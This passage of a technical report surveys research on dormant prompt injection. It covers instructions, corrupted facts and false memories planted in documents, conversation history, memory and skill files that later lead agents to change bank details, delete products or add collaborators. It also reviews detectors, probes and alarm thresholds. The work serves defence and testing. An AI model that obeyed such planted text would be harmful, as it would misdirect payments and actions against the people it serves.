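
Thirty trials give only a rough estimate. A common way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval. If a share $\hat p$ of $n$ trials succeeds, the 95% interval, with $z = 1.96$, is

$\dfrac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$

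Attacks on Codex succeeded in 13 of 30 trials, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Attacks on Copilot succeeded in 21 of 30, which gives a range of 52% to 83%. The two ranges overlap, so these trials can't establish which product is safer. If all 30 attacks on a product fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%. Even with so few trials, the difference between dormant and immediate attacks is far too large to be due to chance.

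The choice of models limits the result more than the sample size does. Codex ran a "mini" model at a low reasoning setting, Gemini CLI ran a Flash-Lite model, Claude Code ran Haiku 4.5, and Cursor and Copilot ran fast models of their own. A company using a larger model in the same product can't assume the rate will be the same or lower. Szczepaniak and colleagues also compared the dormant attacks with only one plain style of immediate attack, and they acknowledge that a stronger one might narrow the gap.

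The researchers released the preprint while they were still notifying the affected vendors, and they withheld the attack texts until the vendors had time to respond. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the same trials to check the product results.

### Three strategies in three stores

In the tests so far, the planted text only had to last from one turn of a conversation to the next. Li and colleagues tested whether planted text also works from memory and skill files. They wrote 474 basic cases: 162 plain dormant instructions, 162 that need a missing detail from the user, and 150 corrupted facts. Each case had four versions. Three placed the text in the conversation, memory or a skill file, and in the fourth the attack had to succeed during the first request. They ran all 1,896 resulting cases on seven models.

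Li and colleagues simulated the 330 tools by having another language model write a plausible result whenever an agent called one. This let them test door locks and bank transfers without harming anyone, but a simulated bank doesn't apply a real bank's security checks.

| Strategy | Same request (%) | Conversation history (%) | Memory (%) | Skills (%) | Mean of the three stores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
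| Plain dormant instruction | 8.8 | 27.0 | 32.4 | 39.2 | 32.9 |
| Instruction that needs a missing detail | 0.5 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 39.0 | 32.1 |
| Corrupted fact | 14.1 | 68.9 | 40.7 | 58.8 | 56.1 |

Li and colleagues give lower averages of 26.8%, 24.2% and 45.6% for the three strategies because they include the same-request attacks. The last column in the table covers only the delayed attacks.

Corrupted facts were the most successful strategy in every store. The agent does what the user asked but uses a wrong value, so it doesn't have to accept a new instruction. In one case, a user asked Qwen3.5-Flash to remove a discontinued product from an online shop. The model asked for confirmation before deleting anything when the false product number arrived during the same request, but it deleted the wrong product when the number was already in the conversation history. In the supplier example, a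 log of the agent's tool calls would show only the payment that the employee requested.

For the attacks with a missing detail, Li and colleagues used a simulated user who almost always answered the agent's questions. Agents collected everything they needed in 50.9% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 62.4% of those. In one run, the user asked about coffee shops. The agent asked for the name of a private code repository and of a collaborator, added the collaborator, and then listed the coffee shops. A real user might wonder why a search for coffee shops required a repository name, so the success rate with real users may be lower.

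Unlike the matched pairs, the table doesn't isolate the effect of delay. The same-request attacks used wording adapted from an earlier benchmark, while Li and colleagues developed separate templates for the stores and refined them on a handful of practice cases. Better wording could therefore explain some of the difference between 8.8% and the later columns.

The test agents also had standing instructions to review their memory at the start of every request and to read the relevant skill before using a tool. An assistant that consults its notes less often would have fewer chances to act on planted instructions. It would probably act on them less often, though it would also be less useful.

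To check the results outside the simulation, Li and colleagues ran 150 tasks in OpenCode, an existing agent program, with real files, databases and web requests in isolated workspaces. Attacks succeeded in 40.0% of tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2, but the models differed by attack type. Plain dormant instructions worked in 46% of tasks on Qwen3.5-Plus and 18% on DeepSeek-V3.2, while corrupted facts worked in 60% and 74%, respectively. The replication confirms that delayed attacks work with real tools, but it can't show whether delay makes them work better because it had no same-request attacks for comparison.

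### What remains after twenty interactions

Two turns is a short wait compared with the nine days the supplier's PDF lay dormant, during which the assistant would have handled many other requests. Li and colleagues tested longer waits by inserting harmless requests between planting and trigger, up to the twentieth interaction.

The success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% in conversation history, from 49.3% to 42.7% in memory, and from 68.5% to 63.1% in skills. Each figure comes from about 150 runs, so the small declines in memory and skills could be chance, but the decline in conversation history almost certainly isn't. This pattern fits how the stores work. Newer messages bury the planted text as a conversation grows, but searching memory or reading a skill file can bring it back unchanged.

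These results cover only one model, Qwen3.5-Plus, and only corrupted facts. Szczepaniak and colleagues stopped at two turns and name longer sessions as future work. These studies therefore don't measure how long a conditional instruction, such as the one in the supplier's PDF, survives. It might be less likely to survive than a false fact, because a summary of a long conversation could drop the condition or the whole instruction.

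Counting interactions also differs from counting days. If nobody uses an assistant for a month, its conversation history doesn't grow, and text planted there stays as prominent as it was on the day it arrived.

### What the "time" triggers tested

An appendix to Li and colleagues' paper reports how often different triggers set off a plain dormant instruction in the conversation history. Triggers that depended on the agent's tool call worked in 12.0% of cases on both Qwen3.5-Plus and Qwen3.5-Flash, while "time" triggers worked in 88.0% of cases on Qwen3.5-Plus and 82.0% on Qwen3.5-Flash. There were 50 cases of each kind, so 12.0% is six successes and 88.0% is 44. The Wilson intervals for those two rates, 6% to 24% and 76% to 94%, are far apart.

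However, the time cue was only a remark about a deadline in the user's later request, not the arrival of a date or hour.

Other additions worked almost as well:

| Cue in the later request | Qwen3.5-Plus (%) | Qwen3.5-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, trigger tied to the tool call | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| A deadline | 88.0 | 82.0 |
| An expression of stress | 86.0 | 76.0 |
| A place or keyword | 72.0 | 64.0 |
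| Two cues together | 78.0 | 72.0 |

A user who mentioned feeling stressed set off the payload nearly as often as one who mentioned a deadline. The figures therefore show that a remark accompanying a request can be a much stronger trigger than the tool call the request leads to, not that models are especially responsive to time. Szczepaniak and colleagues similarly found that "thanks" worked better as a trigger than verbs that ask for a task.

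To test a date trigger directly, researchers could plant an instruction meant to fire on a certain date, then give the agent the same user request while changing the date it sees from before the trigger date to after it.

### Saving, retrieving and using a false memory

An attack can fail because the assistant declines to save the planted text, doesn't find it again, or finds it and ignores it. A single success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures. Pulipaka and colleagues measured saving, retrieval and use separately.

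The planted texts are mostly false statements about the user, such as that they prefer a certain brand or usually upload exported files to a certain address. In this report's terms, they are closer to corrupted facts than to instructions with a condition. The attack text came from an automated search for wording that works in many documents, so the results apply to a determined attacker.

The first stage used 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The memory was meant to change what the assistant says in 500 pairs and what an agent does in the other 200. The later stages ran in new sessions without the original document, and half of the later requests were about the same subject as the false memory. The table shows the results for agent actions in the design where the model itself decides what to save.

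| Model | Saved (%) | Retrieved, related / unrelated request (%) | Used once retrieved, related / unrelated request (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0 | 98 / 13 | 83 / 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5 | 96 / 13 | 79 / 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 94 / 14 | 60 / 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 95 / 13 | 89 / 17 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0 | 95 / 18 | 82 / 12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5 | 95 / 15 | 80 / 11 |

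The models differed most in what they saved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected nearly all the memories about agent actions and often told the user that the document contained a suspicious request. When the GPT models didn't save a memory, they usually just answered the question without mentioning the attempt. Sonnet was less strict about conversational memories, saving 64.2% of them, compared with 99.8% for GPT-5.5.

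Once a memory was in the store, the subject of the later request mattered more than the model did. The retrieval software, which used a separate model to pick relevant memories, found the false one for at least 94% of related requests and at most 18% of unrelated ones. The models also used the false memory more often for related requests. For example, an agent is likely to retrieve and obey a false memory about file uploads when the user asks it to export a file, but unlikely to do so for an unrelated request. A tester who tries only random requests will therefore miss most of the effect.

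The best-known figure from this work, 60–89%, should be interpreted with care because it is described in three ways. The introduction gives it as a rate of retrieval. The abstract on the conference page for *Hidden in Memory* gives it as the share of successful injections that led to the attacker's intended action, and the abstract of the longer paper gives it as the share of successful retrievals that did. The table supports the last description, since its values from 60% to 89% show how often an agent used a memory after retrieving it, and only for related requests.

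Pulipaka and colleagues also took attacks that had succeeded in the main tests and tried them by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22. Claude's result confirms that those attacks also work on the real product. It doesn't contradict the 6.5% above, because only attacks that had already succeeded were tried.

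### Multiplying the stages

The chance that the whole attack works is the product of the three stages:

$P(\text{works}) = P(\text{saved}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{saved}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{saved and retrieved})$

For GPT-5.4, agent actions and related requests, this gives

$0.970 \times 0.98 \times 0.83 = 0.789$

or 79%. For unrelated requests it gives $0.970 \times 0.13 \times 0.14 = 0.018$, or about 2%.

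Pulipaka and colleagues also report coupled rates, the share of attacks that got through all three stages. For agent actions and related requests, these ran from 3.0% to 66.0% across the six models. GPT-5.4's product is therefore at least 13 points above its coupled rate, which can be no higher than 66.0%. At the low end, Claude Sonnet 4.6's product is 3.7%, close to the lowest coupled rate.

The equation is exact only if the later stages use the memories that the model saved. Sonnet saved too few false memories to give reliable rates for those stages, so Pulipaka and colleagues tested retrieval and use on the same number for every model, whether or not that model would have saved them. But a model may save the milder memories or reword the ones it saves, and either could make them less effective later. Chance may also account for part of the gap, because each later rate comes from only about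 100 sessions.

The separate rates help testers find the weakest stage and predict the effect of a design change. Some products put every saved memory into each new chat, which raises the retrieval rate to 100%. For GPT-5.4 and unrelated requests, this raises the estimated risk from 2% to almost 14% ($0.970 \times 1 \times 0.14 = 0.136$) with no change to the model. To measure overall risk, however, a tester should run the whole chain and count the successes.

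### Why the studies rank models differently

Two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, appear in the results of both Li and colleagues and Pulipaka and colleagues. In Li and colleagues' tests of corrupted facts in memory, attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 (14.0%) than against Gemini (36.7%). In Pulipaka and colleagues' tests of agent actions, multiplying the stage rates gives 79% for GPT-5.4 and 57% for Gemini. For conversational goals, GPT-5.4 again had the lower rate, at 39% against Gemini's 66%.

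Much of this comes from differences in the attack. Li and colleagues used one fixed template per strategy and store, developed on a different model. Pulipaka and colleagues searched for wording that makes assistants save things, and GPT-5.4 was very susceptible to it. A low rate with a simple template may only mean that nobody had searched for wording that works on that model.

The software around the model also affects the results. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated each vendor's standing instructions, memory tool and way of presenting documents. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when they gave it another vendor's set-up. In a design where a separate model decides what to save, changing that model moved the average save rate from 24.3% to 63.8%. Li and colleagues gave every model the same set-up, which makes the comparison fairer but the test conditions less like the products people use.

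Pulipaka and colleagues' standard of success was also looser than Li and colleagues' fixed rules, because a language model judged whether the assistant's behaviour reflected the false memory.

Finally, an attack can fail because the model isn't good enough to carry it out. Li and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with plain dormant instructions. The smallest, Qwen3-4B, carried out none of the instructions stored in memory but 27.2% of those in conversation history. Li and colleagues suggest that it had trouble using its memory at all. The largest, Qwen3-32B, carried out 11.7% of those in memory and 52.5% of those in conversation history. If an organisation replaces a weak model with a stronger one, old planted text may start to work.

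Even within one study, how models rank can depend on where the instructions are stored. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 9.3% of the plain dormant instructions in conversation history and 92.6% of those in skills, while Llama-3.3-70B carried out 42.0% and 0.0%, respectively. None of the three studies includes a model released after August 2026, so their rates give a buyer of a newer model a reason to test it but don't predict how it will behave.

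### A test for the supplier assistant

The accounts department can combine the three designs in a copy of its assistant, with invented suppliers and a test account in place of the attacker's. The payload should do what the department fears most, which is to change a supplier's bank details. Testers would prepare several versions of each price list:

| Planted text in the PDF | Later request | What the run measures |
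|---|---|---|
| None | Approve an invoice | How often the assistant changes bank details by mistake |
| Immediate instruction | Approve an invoice | Resistance to ordinary injection |
| Dormant instruction | Approve an invoice | Exposure to the delayed form |
| Dormant instruction | An unrelated question | Whether the instruction really waits |
| False statement about the bank | Pay an invoice | Exposure to corrupted facts |

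The approval should come in a new chat, as it did in the original example. In some runs, the testers should make twenty ordinary requests between planting the text and giving the approval. For every run, they would record whether the assistant saved the text, whether it retrieved it, and whether it called the tool that edits the supplier record.

If no attack succeeds, more runs give stronger evidence that the success rate is low. The upper end of the 95% Wilson interval is then $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is 11% for 30 runs and 1.3% for 300. The 300 runs should use many different price lists and wordings, because repeating one document 300 times measures only the assistant's response to that document.

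## Scanning documents before the model reads them

An ingestion scan has to find the planted instruction in the supplier's PDF without knowing the trigger. Its success depends at least as much on the text the detector receives and the examples it was trained on as on the detector's design.

### From file to decision

The scanner first extracts all the text the model will receive, which can be more than a person sees on the page. A PDF can contain white text on a white background, a web page can contain comments that browsers don't display, and a spreadsheet can have hidden columns. File properties such as the title may reach the model too. Pulipaka and colleagues tested document scanners with text planted in HTML comments and in the block of settings at the top of a file. It is safest to scan the output of the assistant's own file reader, because a separate reader may skip text that the assistant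 would receive. If the assistant also receives images of the pages, the scanner needs to extract the words in those images.

The next step, normalisation, converts variants of the same text into one form. The software replaces look-alike characters with standard ones, decodes encoded passages and removes invisible characters. It should record any invisible characters before removing them, since documents such as price lists rarely need them. Normalisation should also handle line breaks. AgentDojo, for example, re-wraps long passages when it formats tool results, so Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, couldn't rely on searching for the original string to find text planted there.

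Formatting can cause false alarms. When Liu stripped the markup from harmless README files, the false-positive rate of a detector called PIGuard fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. A scanner should discard tags but keep the text inside them, including comments.

The scanner then divides the text into short, overlapping windows and scores each one separately. Without windows, one planted sentence may barely affect the score of a ten-page document. Windows also help because most of the detectors in Liu's tests read only the beginning of a long input, often the first 512 tokens.

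Finally, the scanner combines the window scores, usually by taking the highest, and the software acts on the result. It can pass the document to the assistant, quarantine it, or send it to a person or a slower detector for review. Quarantine must keep the file out of the current conversation, the search index and memory, or the text may return later. *RAISED* (2026) describes an automatic version, in which a detector checks every new tool result and the software replaces any flagged result with a notice that data was omitted. For the supplier's PDF, this would remove the prices along with the planted instruction. A scanner that can locate the instruction could remove only that passage.

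### Four kinds of detector

Pattern rules look for fixed words or arrangements of words, such as a condition word shortly before a request to send or delete something. They are fast, and an administrator can see why a rule fired. They work well for signs with a fixed form, such as invisible characters, but conditional instructions vary too much for rules to cover. Szczepaniak and colleagues made test examples by combining 32 sentence patterns, 10 condition words, 24 triggers and 104 payloads, which gives 798,720 versions. Rules can also flag harmless business documents, which are full of conditional instructions, such as a request to call the supplier if a delivery arrives damaged. Neither Szczepaniak and colleagues nor Liu tested pattern rules, so neither reports a recall figure for them.

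A text classifier learns from examples that people have labelled as planted or harmless, then scores new text. PIGuard and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 are small language models adapted to produce a score instead of text. They need only the document, so the same classifier can protect assistants from different vendors.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer uses to represent every token. PIShield, for example, computes a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that the 13th layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces for the last token. This adds about 0.6 milliseconds if the assistant runs on the same model, which has to read the text anyway, but running a separate model for the probe takes about 139 milliseconds per document. A company that rents its model usually can't see the activations, so the vendor would have to run the probe. Anthropic runs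 probes on tool results in many of its products, according to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026).

A language model can also be asked whether a document contains instructions planted for an AI system. It can take meaning into account and quote the suspicious passage, which makes removal or review easier. However, this takes around a second per item, so Kale and Vishwanath describe it as a second check on text that a faster detector has already flagged.

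### Released detectors against dormant instructions

Szczepaniak and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and PIShield on documents and on an agent's tool results. The document test used 1,870 documents with a dormant instruction in the middle and 3,998 harmless ones from e-mail archives, Wikipedia, web pages and collections of chat prompts. For the agent test, the researchers recorded the tool results that an undefended Llama-3.3-70B received in AgentDojo, then ran each detector over the recordings. They counted an attack as blocked if the detector flagged any tool result in that run.

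| Detector as released | AUC, documents | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, documents (%) | False-positive rate needed to catch every planted document (%) | Attacks that still succeed, agent test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 34.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.954 | 52.7 | 46.0 | 22.7 |
| PIGuard | 0.891 | 40.5 | 91.6 | 31.7 |
| PIShield | 0.740 | 13.4 | 97.1 | 9.7 |

The undefended rate is 34.3% in the table but about 27% over all runs, because the table leaves out runs that exceeded the model's length limit. The agent test counts blocked attacks accurately, since a blocked instruction can't take effect and a run with a missed one goes as it would have without scanning. The test doesn't measure how many ordinary tasks false alarms would have spoiled.

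In the paper's results, Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of planted documents, and PIShield caught 56.6% of malicious tool results in the agent test. These results contradict a claim elsewhere in the paper that released detectors catch at most 18.8% of malicious tool results at a 1% false-positive rate.

At its default threshold of 0.5, Prompt Guard 2 flags only 16.5% of the planted documents, despite having the highest AUC of the three.

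### Why the ranking reversed in the agent test

PIShield was the weakest detector on documents but the strongest in the agent test, where it cut the attack success rate by almost three-quarters. Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute this to the different inputs. Many of the documents were short passages written like chat prompts, while the tool results in the agent test were longer blocks of structured data.

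Their results for each type of document suggest how this could happen. At its default threshold, PIShield flagged 97.6% of harmless texts from Alpaca, a collection of instructions for training chat models, and none from Wikipedia. It was apparently detecting instructions whether or not they were planted. Because so many of the harmless documents contained instructions, the researchers had to set a very high threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, and most planted documents scored below it. If harmless tool results contain few instructions, a lower threshold can keep false alarms at 1% and catch more attacks.

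PIGuard, by contrast, caught 40.5% of planted documents but only 1.2% of malicious tool results. Liu's separate tests suggest that this is because PIGuard needs a high threshold to avoid flagging harmless tool results. At its default threshold, it flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results, including a confirmation that a password had been changed. Reducing false alarms to 1% meant raising the threshold above the scores of nearly all the attacks, and Liu found that PIGuard then caught only 2.1% of immediate injections in AgentDojo, close to the 1.2% for dormant ones.

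The accounts department could therefore learn little from a vendor's results on e-mails about how well a scanner handles records from the supplier database, and needs figures for both.

### What retraining changes

None of the three detectors had been trained on dormant instructions. Szczepaniak and colleagues retrained them on about 32,000 documents and trained their own detector, DeFuse, on the same set. Half of the documents were harmless, a quarter contained dormant instructions and a quarter contained immediate ones.

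| Detector after training on dormant instructions | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate, documents (%) | Attacks that still succeed, agent test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 87.8 | 7.5 |
| PIGuard | 89.5 | 8.1 |
| PIShield | 99.2 | 29.2 |
| DeFuse | 99.6 | 25.8 |

Retraining greatly improved Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard in both tests. Their designs stayed the same, so they had missed dormant instructions mainly because they lacked suitable training examples. The retrained versions still let through 12.9% and 8.0% of the immediate attacks in the agent test, so anyone using a scanner for dormant instructions still needs to test for ordinary injection.

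The two detectors with the best recall on documents did worst in the agent test, largely because of how the researchers applied them. PIShield read at most 256 tokens of each document during retraining but up to 4,096 in the agent test, so the last token's activations no longer resembled those it had learned from. The researchers consider the 9.7% for the original version more reliable. DeFuse's 25.8% comes from a problem with its threshold.

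High recall on documents may also reflect familiar wording, because the same generator produced the training and test examples and it reuses sentences. The researchers removed about 130 test documents whose payloads also appeared in training, but the remaining documents still used the same sentence patterns. They say the gains from retraining are limited to text like the training data.

Classifiers can also learn shortcuts, features that separate the training examples but have nothing to do with the attack. In an earlier version of the data, the planted examples were bare sentences of about 20 words, while the harmless documents had about 120. A classifier could label nearly every example correctly by checking its length. The researchers fixed this by placing each planted sentence inside a longer document.

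Retraining also seems to have taught two scanners another shortcut, treating Wikipedia text itself as a sign of an attack. After one pass through the training data, Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless Wikipedia text but caught only 32.8% of dormant instructions planted in Wikipedia articles. After three passes, it caught 76.4% of them but also flagged 47.2% of the harmless articles, while its overall accuracy rose slightly from 93.8% to 94.1%. PIGuard's false-positive rate on Wikipedia text reached 39.2%. The retrained PIShield flagged only 0.3% of harmless Wikipedia text, perhaps because its probe has just 4,097 adjustable numbers and so has less room to learn such a rule. A buyer should ask for false-positive rates by type of document, because an average can hide a high rate on one type.

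### How DeFuse scores a document

DeFuse is a small text classifier designed to scan every retrieved document without noticeable delay. It divides a document into windows of 15 words, each starting 5 words after the last. A document of $n$ words, where $n$ is at least 15, has

$N = \left\lfloor \dfrac{n-15}{5} \right\rfloor + 1$

windows. A 100-word e-mail has 18 and a 500-word one has 98. Any passage of up to 11 words falls entirely within at least one window. The planted sentences in the tests had a median of about 20 words, so a window usually contains most of the sentence but not all of it.

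DeFuse then uses FastText to convert each window into a vector, a list of 384 numbers. FastText builds a word's vector from the short sequences of letters in the word, so related forms such as "approve" and "approval" get similar vectors. It learns these vectors from the training documents. DeFuse responds mainly to vocabulary and characteristic phrasing, because FastText doesn't analyse a sentence the way a large language model does.

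The next component is a linear support vector machine. It multiplies each of the 384 numbers by a learned weight and adds the results. If $v_i$ is the vector for window $i$, $w$ the weights and $b$ a constant, the score is

$s_i = g(w \cdot v_i + b)$

where $g$ converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. The score for the whole document is the highest window score:

$S = \max(s_1, \ldots, s_N)$

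DeFuse flags the document if $S$ exceeds the threshold. In the supplier's PDF, most windows would contain only product names and prices, but those covering the planted sentence should score much higher. A reviewer can go straight to the highest-scoring window. Taking the maximum also prevents a long price list from diluting the planted sentence's high score, although each extra window adds another chance of a false alarm.

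Szczepaniak and colleagues compared 20 combinations of text encoder and classifier before choosing this one. FastText gave better results than the larger encoders they tried, which model whole sentences. On a laptop, the full scan took an average of 0.9 milliseconds for a 100-word document and 2.9 milliseconds for a 500-word one. The position of the planted sentence made almost no difference to detection, with an AUC of at least 0.9998 at all five positions they tested.

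### Familiar and unfamiliar wording

DeFuse's near-perfect results depend on familiar wording. In one test, it caught every planted instruction and flagged 3.6% of the harmless e-mails, with the threshold set to allow about 5% false alarms on 100-word e-mails.

For a harder test, the researchers trained DeFuse on 70% each of the sentence patterns, opening phrases, condition words, triggers and payloads. They then tested it on combinations of the rest, again inside 100-word documents, and repeated this with ten different divisions. On average, DeFuse caught 88.0% of the unfamiliar instructions and flagged 4.7% of harmless documents. With familiar wording, it had caught every instruction at nearly the same false-positive rate. To catch every unfamiliar instruction, it would have had to flag 46% of the harmless documents.

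The 88.0% is a better estimate of performance in practice than the figures above 99%, but it may still be too high. The new phrases came from the same kind of generator and covered the same nine kinds of goal. The attacker also did not try to avoid detection, and one who rephrased the condition to do so might be caught less often.

According to an appendix to the paper, DeFuse was never evaluated on the document set used to retrain the other detectors, but the main tables include results for it on that set. The test with unfamiliar wording used separate data, so this discrepancy doesn't affect the 88.0% result.

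### Three success rates for one detector

In the agent test, DeFuse reduced the attack success rate from 34.3% to 3.0% when the researchers allowed false alarms on 5% of harmless tool results. When they aimed for 1%, the attack success rate fell only to 25.8%.

The difference comes from how DeFuse scores harmless tool results. About 4.5% of them score at least 0.9999, almost the maximum. No threshold can separate these results finely enough to give a false alarm rate of exactly 1%. The procedure therefore used the next stricter threshold, which flagged only 0.10% of harmless results and missed most attacks.

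Another version of DeFuse, trained only on dormant instructions, let 12.6% of attacks succeed while flagging 0.35% of harmless tool results. A claim that DeFuse stops over 90% of attacks that would otherwise succeed is correct for the 5% setting, but at the strictest setting it stops only about a quarter. Such a claim is therefore of little use to a buyer unless it includes the false-positive rate.

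Szczepaniak and colleagues offer DeFuse and the generator only to vetted researchers who ask for them.

### A language model as document scanner

Pulipaka and colleagues tested five open models as document readers. They inserted text at random sentence boundaries in 900 documents, 200 of them in a multilingual set. The text came from 20 fixed templates. Ten were meant to make an assistant save a memory, and ten used well-known forms of prompt injection, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions. Each model had to report whether it had found an injection and, if so, quote its opening and closing words. The table shows the range over the three sets of documents.

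| Reader | Planted documents flagged (%) | Planted passage located (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 99.9–100 | 95.5–98.5 |
| Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B | 97.9–99.8 | 92.1–96.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.8–97.0 | 63.8–74.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 82.8–88.0 | 47.8–60.0 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 67.5–85.5 | 34.2–47.0 |

No reader flagged a harmless document. Even if the test included a clean version of each of the 900 documents, that result would be consistent with an actual false-positive rate as high as 0.4%.

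Finding the planted text was harder than recognising that a document contained some. GPT-OSS-20B flagged at least 93.8% of documents with planted text but located the passage in no more than 74.5%. Software that relied on it to cut out the planted text would often leave some behind or remove harmless text, so quarantining the whole file is safer with a model like this.

These figures don't show that a language model can find dormant instructions equally well. The memory templates contain a request for the assistant to save something immediately, and only the effects come later. The supplier's PDF contains no such request. The templates were also fixed, whereas the main experiments used optimised attack wording.

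The question given to the screening model also matters. Liu asked two language models whether a tool result was trying to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested. At a 1% false-positive rate on a set of e-mails, tables and code, one model caught 61% of one kind of code attack and 69% of another, but only 1% of attacks that changed how the assistant answered the user's own question. Liu used only one version of the question, so it isn't clear how much of that gap the wording caused. For dormant instructions, it would be sensible to ask explicitly about requests that take effect later and test whether this catches more of them.

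### Probes and what they learn

Pulipaka and colleagues also trained probes on six open models, using 125 documents with and without planted memory instructions. Each model's best single-layer probe had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.99. The middle and later layers gave the clearest signal. Training on passages at the end of documents and testing on passages elsewhere changed the AUC by less than 0.005.

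A probe can detect planted text even when the model doesn't follow it. None of the attacks succeeded on GPT-OSS-20B, yet the best probes on that model had an AUC above 0.98. This is useful for dormant instructions, which a scanner has to detect while the model is still behaving normally. But these probes, like the document reader, were trained on instructions to save a memory immediately, so their performance on conditional instructions is unknown.

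Probes don't transfer easily between models. A first attempt matched two models by comparing the main directions in which their activations vary. Probes transferred this way had an AUC between 0.48 and 0.54, no better than guessing. Rotating one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, a method called Procrustes alignment, raised the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.85. The transfer test used simpler probes, which reached only 0.77 to 0.88 even on the model they were trained for.

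The aligned probes therefore kept much of their ability, but alignment requires activations from both models. A company that changes its assistant's model has to collect these activations before it can use the old probe. With that data and 125 labelled documents, it could probably train a new probe about as easily as align the old one.

A probe can also get a high AUC without detecting the injection itself. Kale and Vishwanath examined the usual way of testing probes on AgentDojo, which compares the moment when an agent has just read an injection with other moments in the same run. They trained a simple classifier on seven numbers, such as the position in the conversation and the length of the tool result, and it had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.98 without using the model's activations.

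At the default threshold, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the same moments with the injection removed, and 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. They also flagged 90% of harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop.

Adding clean runs and harmless notices to the training data reduced false alarms considerably. In applications included in that data, the probe now flagged 17% of the moments without an injection, 11% of the notices and 33% of the harmless instructions. With a threshold based on ordinary traffic, it still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had worked on the agent. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but at the default threshold the probe flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe.

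Kale and Vishwanath tested only immediate injections, but their method suggests that the training data for a detector of dormant ones should include harmless conditional instructions in similar documents, such as a note asking staff to copy in the finance team when they approve an invoice. Otherwise the detector may learn to flag every request with a "when" clause.

### Independent tests from late 2026

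Liu's study, published in October 2026, is the broadest of these independent tests, covering 15 released detectors and two language-model readers. It used immediate injections and didn't include PIShield or DeFuse. To obtain harmless tool results, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each AgentDojo task without any attack or language model. Liu then repeated the calls with planted text in the environment, and the results that changed were the ones that contained an injection. Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline, and also used BIPIA, a set of e-mails, tables and code with planted instructions.

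| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged at the default threshold (%) | Recall at 1%, AgentDojo (%) | Recall at 1%, τ-bench (%) | Recall at 1%, BIPIA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.6 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Prismor | 6.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Sheltron | 10.6 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 57.2 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

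No detector did well on all three sets. PIGuard scored highest on BIPIA, and its published training data contained 1,116 BIPIA examples. The test attacks came from the same source as those examples and appeared in the same kinds of document, though the examples did not include the attacks.

Training on the kind of input being scanned helped detectors more than training on the text of the attacks. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. It caught 52.1% of tool results containing those attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Horizon-Labs, trained on documents and tool results with planted instructions, scored highest on both agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, although Liu found no attack text from either in the public training sources he checked.

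The results also suggest that dormant instructions are harder for some released detectors to catch than immediate ones. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the immediate injections in AgentDojo and 17.6% of the malicious tool results in the agent test by Szczepaniak and colleagues. But the attacks differed in more than timing, since Liu's included conspicuous, explicit commands addressed to the model, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to the delay.

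*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 19 models and 41,824 attack runs, similarly found that safety classifiers built for chat transferred poorly to attacks planted in an agent's environment.

The accounts department can adapt Liu's method to choose a scanner. It would collect the text its assistant receives from price lists, invoices and supplier records during ordinary work, then make copies with dormant instructions inserted. Some of those instructions should use wording that isn't in the vendor's training data. Running each scanner on both sets would show how many of the altered copies it catches and how much ordinary work it would interrupt.

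## Choosing the alarm threshold

A poor threshold can make a good detector useless. When Szczepaniak and colleagues tested DeFuse on 2,000-word documents, its AUC was 0.9978, but at the default threshold of 0.5 it flagged every harmless document.

### How false alarms add up over a document

Suppose each harmless window has a probability $p$ of scoring above the threshold, and a document has $N$ windows. The document passes only if every window scores below the threshold. If the windows are independent, the scanner flags the document with probability

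$1-(1-p)^N$

With $p = 0.01$, an e-mail with 18 windows has a 17% chance of a false alarm. At 402 windows, or slightly more than 2,000 words, the chance is 98%. To keep the rate for whole documents at $\alpha$, the rate per window has to be

$p = 1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N}$

For a 5% document rate, this is 0.28% with 18 windows but only 0.013% with 402, or about one window in 7,800.

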